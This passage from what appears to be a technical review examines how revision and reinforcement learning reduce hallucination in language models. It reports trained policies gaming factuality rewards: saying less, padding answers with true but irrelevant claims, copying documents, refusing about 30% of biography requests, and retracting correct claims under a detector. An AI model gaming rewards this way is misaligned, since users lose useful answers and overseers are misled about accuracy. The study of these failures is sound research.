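The HaluQuestQA results are not enough to rank the methods. LLaMA2 revised about 51 answers three times each, or about 153 revisions. EIR left errors in one revision, each plain prompt in two, and feedback written by the experts in four. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that their model guides revision better than the experts do, but a difference of one against four is too little evidence. With the other two refinement models, a plain prompt did better than EIR.

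The evidence from the larger sets is firmer. On ELI5 with LLaMA2, EIR leads the Generic prompt by 2.25 points, while repeated runs varied by only 0.2 to 0.3. EIR also had the lowest error rate on ASQA with all three refinement models, although its lead on ELI5 is close to zero with Mistral. The feedback therefore seems to help, but how much depends on the model doing the revising.

Comparisons with the original answers make EIR look better than it is. The ELI5 originals are Reddit posts, and LLaMA2 more than halved their error rate by writing new answers instead of revising them. The human evaluation has the same problem. Three annotators compared EIR's answers with the originals on 50 questions from each dataset and preferred EIR's 84% of the time overall (92% on HaluQuestQA, 60% on ASQA and 100% on ELI5). They never compared EIR with the Generic prompt. HaluQuestQA's experts had also mostly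 preferred GPT-4's answers to Reddit users', so the annotators may simply like the way chat models write. On ASQA, the annotators' agreement on which answer was better was 0.02, barely above chance.

TIGERScore is also not well suited to this evaluation. It does not check answers against outside sources, so it can miss an invented detail that sounds plausible. It may also overlook missing information, which EIR is meant to repair. Experts had marked information as missing in the answers used for the feedback data, yet TIGERScore found errors in only ten of the 51 original answers.

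Revision introduced errors, even as measured by TIGERScore. With LLaMA2 on ELI5, EIR repaired 96% of the faulty answers, so those it failed to repair make up about 0.9% of all answers. But 3.8% of all answers had errors after revision, so most of these must have been error-free before. By the same arithmetic, EIR put an error into about 16% of the ASQA answers that had none.

### Tuning on the same experts' preferences

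Sachdeva and colleagues also ran DPO on the experts' overall preferences, using 80% of the 698 questions. These are the percentages of answers with an error, again according to TIGERScore:

| Test questions | LLaMA2-7B | After DPO | Mistral-7B | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA (70) | 18.6 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| ASQA (948) | 26.6 | 28.4 | 62.1 | 60.8 |
| ELI5, general (1,000) | 9.9 | 9.3 | 30.0 | 22.8 |
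| ELI5, science (1,000) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 34.1 | 29.0 |
| ELI5, history (1,000) | 9.6 | 7.6 | 26.2 | 22.2 |

On HaluQuestQA, each tuned model made errors in two fewer answers out of 70. Mistral gained four to seven points on ELI5, while LLaMA2 gained at most two and lost 1.8 points on ASQA. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the loss to ASQA's ambiguous questions, which can have several correct answers, though it is not much larger than the variation between runs.

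DPO did not help with revision either. Using a DPO-tuned LLaMA2-13B as EIR's refinement model raised the error rate from 0.65% to 4.57% on HaluQuestQA, from 16.6% to 22.6% on ASQA and from 3.8% to 5.7% on ELI5. On ASQA, the untuned model did better when simply asked to improve the answer. The errors on ASQA were milder after tuning, though, with TIGERScore's severity score falling from 0.51 to 0.45.

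The choice of pairs is the most likely explanation. In about four fifths of them, the preferred answer came from GPT-4 and the rejected one from a Reddit user. Models can most easily learn from such pairs to write like GPT-4, which chat models mostly do already. Both answers in each FactTune pair came from the same model and the label compared only their accuracy, so style could explain less of the difference. HaluQuestQA's labels also reflect overall quality, and it has only about 560 training pairs, compared with FactTune's 13,000. HaluQuestQA's pairs contain no feedback, so they don't teach a model to revise. Sachdeva and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

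### Edits based on retrieved evidence

EIR's refinement model has to supply any new facts from memory. FAVA, the detector that marks six types of error, edits an answer with retrieved passages in front of it. Mishra and colleagues compared it with prompted editors on biographies by three models, scored with FActScore:

| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
|---|---|---|---|
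| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT with documents | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 | 52.6 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 with documents | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

The prompted editors lowered the score in nine of twelve cases, so asking a capable model to fix an answer can easily make it worse. Evidence helped every editor but did not always make up for poor editing. FAVA's score also depended on the passages it received. On Alpaca 13B's biographies, it scored 44.2 with one retrieved passage, 47.0 with five, and 50.1 when one of the five was the introduction to the subject's Wikipedia article.

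When people checked 50 outputs, they judged 64% of FAVA's edits correct, compared with 17% for ChatGPT with documents. The scores rose even though more than a third of FAVA's edits were wrong. Deleting a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't support raises FActScore as much as deleting a false one.

Deleting an unsupported claim is the safest repair, but it can also remove supported information. In an example from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a claim combines an unsupported date with a supported prison sentence, and deleting it removes both. Rewriting can keep the supported half. Substituting a sentence from the source can produce a very poor replacement, as in another example where a line about the menu replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience. All three repairs reduced the share of answers that model judges labeled hallucinatory, but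 one judge still flagged 65% of the 916 rewritten answers and another flagged 98%.

### Rewarding corrections and retractions with probes

A policy can also learn to do the revising itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B to reconsider claims that probes flag in its own answers. Their setup uses four probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations:

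1. Two probes monitor the answer. One finds the claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is false.
2. For a flagged claim, the policy chooses to maintain it, correct it or retract it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
3. The other two probes estimate whether the correction or the retraction succeeded. This estimate is the reward for reinforcement learning, after a language model has filtered out vague or unreadable attempts.

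Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels by checking about five million claims with web search and grading some 660,000 attempts to repair false ones. Before reinforcement learning, only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the false claim. A model can often identify a doubtful claim without being able to correct it. To keep the policy from retracting everything, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction.

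The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues instead trained a policy on Gemma's own written scores, and it hallucinated more than before.

With the monitor running and the best of 32 attempts for each flagged claim, the number of false claims fell by 58%. Averages over three runs show where the reduction came from:

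| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained policy without the monitor | 15.8 |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as the policy writes | 9.6 |
| After subtracting repaired claims and adding true ones wrongly changed | 7.4 |

The largest drop comes from inserting the repairs while the answer is still in progress. After a correction, the policy writes more carefully and makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. Even without reinforcement learning, the original model with the same monitor made about 31% fewer errors by this measure. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded repairs brought the reduction to 39% in a single run, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-trained policy with the monitor. Without the monitor, that policy made only 10% fewer errors than the original model.

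The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so about two thirds of all false claims went unrepaired. This counts retracted claims as repaired, as in the last row, although the reader still sees the false claim before its retraction.

The policy also came to depend completely on the detector, although about 15% of the detector's flags were wrong. Before training, Gemma defended 29% to 44% of the true claims that were flagged by mistake. After training it defended almost none, which fits the reward scheme, because maintaining a claim earned nothing. As a result, it changed or withdrew about one true claim per answer. In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy corrected a real mistake, then said it had never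 heard of the case, but kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

Gemini both labelled the training data and evaluated the results, so the 58% may partly reflect the model having learned Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked the labels by hand, but measuring that effect would require a different evaluator.

### Revision compared with tuning

Revision adds computation to every answer, whereas tuning is done once. EIR took half an hour on one graphics processor to revise the HaluQuestQA test answers, or roughly 35 seconds each. Tuning LLaMA2-13B on the experts' preferences took two hours, and the tuned model was no slower to use. Probes make both tuning and revision cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards with probes for 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064. This comparison leaves out the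 cost of Gemini's original labels. Most of the benefit also still depends on running the monitor with every answer.

The quality of revision depends on how often it damages correct text. Take again the detector that catches 80% of wrong sentences and flags 10% of correct ones, and suppose that a refinement model rewrites everything flagged. Let $f$ be the share of wrong sentences it fixes, and $s$ the share of correct ones it spoils. For 1,000 sentences of which 100 are wrong, the number of errors changes by

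$$90\,s - 80\,f .$$

If $f$ is one half, revision helps as long as the model spoils fewer than 44% of the correct sentences it receives. When only 20 sentences are wrong, the change is $98s - 16f$ and the limit drops to 8%, so a refinement model that improves a weak policy's answers can make a better policy's answers worse.

Revision worked well on a narrow subject with good sources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against heart-disease guidelines, rewrites refuted claims and checks again. An audit found 284 hallucinated claims in the first drafts, but only 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%) had a genuine error. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 errors in those answers. The verifier also still refuted 27 correct claims in the final answers, and the system weakened medically defensible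 claims until the verifier no longer refuted them.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how many claims gained support after a revision and how much of the supported content was kept. Neither TIGERScore's error rates nor FActScore measures how much supported content was kept.

In tuning, the detector's random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but in revision each wrong flag can spoil an answer that someone reads, although it affects only that answer. Systematic mistakes harm both approaches, and they can pass from revision to tuning when revised answers become training data. *FactCorrector* (2026) offers VELI5 for that purpose, a collection of questions and answers from ELI5 that an automatic system has checked claim by claim and corrected. A model that learns from them may also learn the checker's mistakes.

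## Online reinforcement learning and the incentive to say less

DPO trains on answers that the policy generated before training began, which resemble its current answers less and less as the policy changes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers throughout training. But each round of new answers is also another opportunity for the policy to learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. When the score measures factual accuracy, the easiest way to exploit it is to make fewer claims, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer errors.

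### How GRPO works

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm behind fine-grained RLHF, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that model with the average of a group:

1. The policy writes several answers to one question.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
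4. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
5. The updated policy writes answers to the next question.

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. If all four score the same, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. A cap limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and most versions also keep RLHF's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

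GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it has the same flaw as DPO. If the reply about the Great Fire scores above its group's average, the sentence about Inigo Jones becomes more likely too. Over many groups, the sentence should still become less likely, because answers that contain it score lower on average than answers that don't.

The original formula also averages the update over an answer's tokens, so a long bad answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both that averaging and the step that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

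### A scorer that keeps up

Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before they answer. On six sets of long-form questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than its counterpart (27 against 22), but R1 gave fewer (27 against 31). Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct maths and code but not factual accuracy. All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may differ in current systems.

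Applying the same kind of training to facts requires a fast scorer, because the policy can't be updated until its answers are scored. Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers each. The original VeriScore takes two minutes per answer, so scoring all 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days. Their faster version sends all the sentences of an answer to the claim extractor at once, then searches for evidence and verifies all the claims in parallel. It takes under five seconds per answer, which cuts the total to about 22 hours. The scorer needed 32 graphics processors, nearly as many as the 40 used to generate the answers and train the policy.

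### A reward in three parts

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The logarithm rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The last term pays $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer $y$ better than the reference model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$.

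Compare a short answer in which 9 of 10 claims are supported with a long one in which 36 of 50 are, leaving out the last term:

| | 9 of 10 | 36 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed precision | 0.818 | 0.706 |
| $\log(1+F)$ | 2.303 | 3.611 |
| Reward with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.841 | 0.742 |
| Reward with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.048 | 1.067 |

The short answer scores much higher than the longer one at the lower weight and slightly lower at the higher weight. The two scores are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.086.

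The incentive to say less is easier to see one claim at a time. Suppose the policy could add one more claim to the short answer, with probability $p$ that the evidence supports it. With the precision term alone, the addition raises the expected reward only if

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1} = \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.82 .$$

The model therefore does better to leave out a claim that is 75% likely to be right, even if a reader would want it. The minimum probability for adding a claim rises with the accuracy of the existing answer. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 73%.

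The added 1 in the denominator, however, penalizes very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, while one with ten supported claims out of ten scores 0.91. Amatya and colleagues point out that the precision term therefore rewards additional claims at any fixed precision, even when the detail weight is zero.

### DPO against GRPO

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used Llama 4 to write 7,000 questions modelled on real chats and on LongFact prompts. On 3,000 of these, they trained the 8B model to imitate the most accurate of its own ten answers to each question, including the chain of thought. They then trained it further on the rest with either DPO or GRPO.

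For DPO, they took the pair of answers to each question with the widest gap in precision, if the gap was more than 10 points and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without the length limit the model can learn brevity instead of accuracy. About 3,700 questions had a suitable pair.

These are averages over the six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's:

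| | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After imitation and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO match on precision, but GRPO's answers contain a few more supported claims and the judge finds them much more useful. Online training is not the only difference between the two, because precision alone decided the DPO pairs while the GRPO reward also included a comparison with a reference answer. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with only the precision term, the win rate was 43.5%, so about 6 points of the 17-point gap between DPO and GRPO come from training online and 11 from the extra reward term.

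The same experiments show what each part of the reward does:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

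The main results use the third model, so their figures for the three-part reward come from a version with the detail term switched off.

The model in the second row has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the original, so a developer who looked only at those two numbers would have chosen it. It also has the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. When Chen and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

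Some of this may remain in the final model. On the hard split of FACTORY, which asks for obscure details, its precision rose from 22% to 55% and its supported claims from 8 to 20 per answer. A model with 8 billion parameters is very unlikely to have learned those details from rewards on 4,000 other questions. The chain of thought may help it recall more, but it may also be giving better-known facts related to the question. GPT-4o slightly preferred the original model's answers on this set, with the final model winning 47% of comparisons.

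No person checked these answers. The final tests used the original VeriScore with different models from those that supplied the rewards. This guards against a policy that has adapted to one verifier, but not against weaknesses in the method itself. Chen and colleagues call human evaluation prohibitively expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer, though at that price checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost $800.

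Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results and mostly failed. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. However, they ran only a tenth of the original training steps and trained a small adapter instead of the whole model, and the reward hardly changed during training, so their result doesn't show that the full training fails.

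They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, and that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. This is a loophole in the reward, but the 36% is poor evidence that training exploited it, because the figure was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long biographies.

### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) drops partial credit. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. A verifier checks the whole answer against the documents in one pass, without extracting claims, so scoring is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

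One might expect an all-or-nothing reward to greatly strengthen the incentive to say less, because an extra claim can never raise the reward and may reduce it to zero. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the policy from writing a single safe sentence.

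With enough of that penalty, the method worked well. These are results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give the share of false or unsupported claims, on biographies and on questions about other subjects that people ask chatbots about. The last is a win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality:

| | Biographies | Other subjects | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
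| DPO, length-matched pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

Training with the binary reward cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). Nearly all the claims the policy dropped were wrong. Mask-DPO, by comparison, lost almost five correct facts per biography. The test also differed usefully from the training reward, because another model judged whether the evidence supported each claim, not just whether anything contradicted it.

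The penalty has to be strong enough, though. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied its weight $\beta$, a value of 0.001 led to overly short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. Yet the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value seems to depend on the model. The researchers also stopped training whenever a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

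A reward that penalizes only contradictions lets the policy invent anything the documents don't mention. To reduce this problem, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each training question and discarded questions with fewer than three. This makes the reward more reliable but largely excludes obscure subjects, where models invent most, from training.

They attribute the binary reward's advantage to its giving no partial credit, which a policy could otherwise earn by writing vague, safe statements. Two of their experiments support this: answer quality still fell when they turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, and it also fell when their own verifier rated answers from 0 to 10. This suggests that reading the answer as a whole and scoring it yes or no both matter. The comparison in the table is less convincing because its VeriScore reward appears to have no term for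 relevance, and the other Chen team had already seen usefulness fall without one. *Only Say What You Know* has since used both rewards as baselines for its calibration-aware method.

Removing the drift penalty shows how much work it does. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 1 only if a reference text supported every claim, and subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content and 0.2 for faulty formatting. They had no drift penalty. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, with the number of supported claims worked out from the other two figures:

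| | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |

On LongFact, the policy's answers each contained six fewer supported claims and about two fewer unsupported ones, which makes them worse for most readers. The biographies improved, but the policy also learned to refuse about 30% of those requests. The share of biographies without any error rose from 5% to 44%, but a refusal counts as error-free, so refusals could account for most of that increase.

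Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost detail. When they rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the original model, its answers got longer, but this gave the lowest accuracy on all three test sets. They also tried rewarding it whenever a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, which had almost no effect. They think the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the policy's shorter ones. They also compared the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of supported claims. The results were similar, though the share gave slightly better claim-level accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that partial credit is the main problem.

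When a model answers from documents, it can also earn a high score for support by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking and compares single sentences instead of whole answers, so that training never reinforces copied or empty ones. It also cites theoretical work showing that a drift penalty does not prevent reward hacking if the scorer occasionally makes very large errors. Repetition can also distort a claim count. The medical model described in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) groups claims that say the same thing, checks one from each group, and weights that claim by how central it is to the answer.

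### Rewarding what an answer should contain

All of these rewards penalise false claims but not missing ones. A count of supported claims also gives the colour of the baker's door the same weight as the date of the Great Fire. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, instead uses a rubric for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the required and optional points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists.

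If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c / r_t & \text{if it misses a required point,} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c / o_t & \text{if it covers all required points.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a rubric for the Great Fire has five required points and four optional ones. An answer that covers four of the required points scores 0.64, no matter how many optional points it adds. An answer that covers all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.90. If a rubric has no optional points, an answer that covers all the required ones scores 0.8.

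The researchers combined coverage with $G$, which is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, and with $W$, which is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. They trained the same model with GRPO on five different rewards, using 4,000 questions, half of them with a document. One reward adapts Chen and colleagues' three parts, with $G$ in place of precision. The results for Qwen3-4B are averages over four test sets, followed by two tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench marks answers against checklists, and the last column is a win rate in creative writing:

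| Reward | Fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| $G$ | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| $G$, detail and $W$ | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| $0.5\,G + 0.5\,C$ | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| $0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$ | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| $C$ | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

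Rewarding only full support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage by more than a quarter. When only coverage was rewarded, coverage rose and the policy wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, but fewer than one answer in ten was fully supported. The rubric judge records only whether an answer covers a point, so a reply that wrongly names Inigo Jones as the architect of the new cathedral might still get credit for mentioning the architect.

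One test set inflates the loss of coverage. On biographies that the models wrote from memory, coverage was about 0.39 for the original model and below 0.05 for every trained version, even the one trained for coverage. This gap accounts for about 70% of the fall from 0.459 to 0.334, and it looks more like a difference in testing than an effect of the rewards. The trade-off is still real, because on questions with a supplied document, rewarding only full support cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and halved the number of factual sentences. With a second model, a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B, average coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163. In early runs, its answers shrank so fast that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

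The combination in the fifth row is "soft" because a single unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for coverage. An answer that covers everything but contains one such sentence gets 0.4, or 0.5 if the judge prefers it. If the reward multiplied $G$ by $C$, that answer would get 0, the same as an answer full of made-up claims. A fully supported answer that covers only half of the required points gets at least 0.66, so support still counts for more.

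This was the only reward that improved on the original model in full support, coverage and both outside tasks for both models. The gains outside the training domain were uneven. Qwen's CL-bench score rose only slightly, from 0.126 to 0.136, while its writing win rate rose from 0.208 to 0.292. For the DeepSeek model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 0.206 to 0.382 and the CL-bench score from 0.064 to 0.095. Rewarding support alone lowered both models' scores on both outside tasks and cut the DeepSeek model's CL-bench score to 0.017, which suggests that a policy that has learned to leave things out does so even on tasks that don't ask for facts.

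Qwen's share of fully supported answers was lower with the soft combination (0.273) than when only support counted (0.412). The better choice depends on the use, since a reader who asks about drug doses, for example, may prefer an incomplete answer to a wrong one. Language models also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the study measures coverage of what GPT-5.4 and Gemini rate as important.

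### Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

When a reasoning model makes a false statement in its chain of thought and then gives a correct answer, a reward for the answer alone reinforces both. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to check the reasoning too. They compared verifying every claim in the chain of thought, verifying only the model's own summary of it, and verifying none of it.

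Checking everything improved answers based on a document but made LongFact answers less accurate. It was also expensive. The researchers suspect that the verifier treated tentative statements, which the model went on to correct, as final errors. Checking the summary worked no better overall than checking nothing. These are the percentages of answers without any error:

| | Supplied document | LongFact | Biographies |
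|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning unchecked | 82.4 | 74.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, summary checked | 79.4 | 73.0 | 44.2 |
| MiMo-7B, reasoning unchecked | 82.3 | 43.0 | 21.2 |
| MiMo-7B, summary checked | 79.4 | 51.5 | 10.0 |

LongFact and the biographies had only 100 questions each, so even MiMo's differences are uncertain. The strongest evidence for checking summaries comes from Qwen's biographies, where 76% of claims were supported with the check and 52% without it.

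*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for very small reasoning models that answer short questions about a supplied text. Before training, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave faithful answers to 67% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its chains of thought contained no unfaithful sentences. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful.

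Their method, FaithRL, has a small verifier check each sentence of the reasoning against the text. If the final answer is right, each faithful sentence earns +1 and each unfaithful one −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain of thought gets −1. When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, the policy also goes back to the point just before it and writes a new continuation, so that training can compare two versions with the same beginning. The table gives averages over five datasets, where "correct" measures the overlap between the answer and a reference answer:

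| | DeepSeek 1.5B: faithful | Correct | Qwen3-1.7B: faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 44.9% | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| GRPO, answer only | 77.3% | 38.7% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2% | 90.2% | 69.5% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

FSPO, the 2025 method that also scores each step, gained much less. The second attempts seem to explain most of FaithRL's lead. Without them, but with the rewards for each sentence still in place, the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, about as often as before training. Scoring the steps is not enough by itself, so these results fit Wang and colleagues' finding better than they first appear to.

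The tasks also differ. A verifier can judge a reasoning step reliably when a supplied text contains the evidence for it, and a one-line answer leaves little room for other errors. Nie and colleagues say their results do not establish that the method works for long-form writing.

The incentive to say less took another form here. Because every faithful sentence earned a reward, the policy filled its reasoning with steps that were correct but added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and a larger penalty each time the policy returns to the same point.

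## What tuning changes: knowledge, caution and transfer to new questions

A tuned model may make fewer false claims because it recalls facts more reliably, leaves out details it would probably get wrong, or writes in a style that the evaluator scores highly. Recall can improve without new knowledge. For example, a model asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize may answer Punta Gorda (correct) in some attempts and Belmopan in others, and training can make the correct answer more frequent.

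The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recall | More | Fewer | Gains where the model half-knows the facts |
| Caution | The same or fewer | Fewer | Shorter answers on obscure subjects |
| Evaluator's style | More, but only by the training evaluator's count | Fewer, but only by that count | That evaluator's score rises, others hardly move |

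Counts of correct and incorrect facts aren't enough to tell whether tuning improved a model's recall or made it more cautious. FactTune's biographies each had five more correct facts and three fewer errors, which looks like better recall. Mask-DPO's biographies had fewer of both, which looks like caution. But a model can also gain a correct fact and lose an error without any improvement in recall, by leaving out a doubtful award and adding a famous film. Questions with a single known answer make it easier to separate the two explanations.

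### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used short questions of this kind. They first measured what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples:

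| Category | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then ran supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on held-out questions, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. When training continued until the model had memorised everything, they did real harm. A simple formula fits the results well:

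$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all costs about 4 points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Learning the locations of obscure places also lowered accuracy on questions about who founded a company, even though the training set had no questions of that type. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions whose answers it had known very well beforehand ("highly known"), compared with 96% when training stopped early. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which names from newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

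The same study has the clearest evidence for better recall. Training on "maybe known" facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other facts in that category, compared with 60.1% after training on "highly known" facts, and barely lowered accuracy on the facts the model knew best. The test facts were not in the training set, so the model had not memorised them from it. But Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and left preference training and long answers for later work.

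Kang, Wallace and colleagues offer an explanation for the harm in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). A model can't work out the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. It then gives that kind of answer whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, half the unfamiliar questions were labelled B and the other half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In a second experiment, "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions, and the model learned to abstain mostly on unfamiliar ones. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, abstention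 no longer depended on familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which questions get the label, not just on how many do.

### When more accurate answers make worse training data

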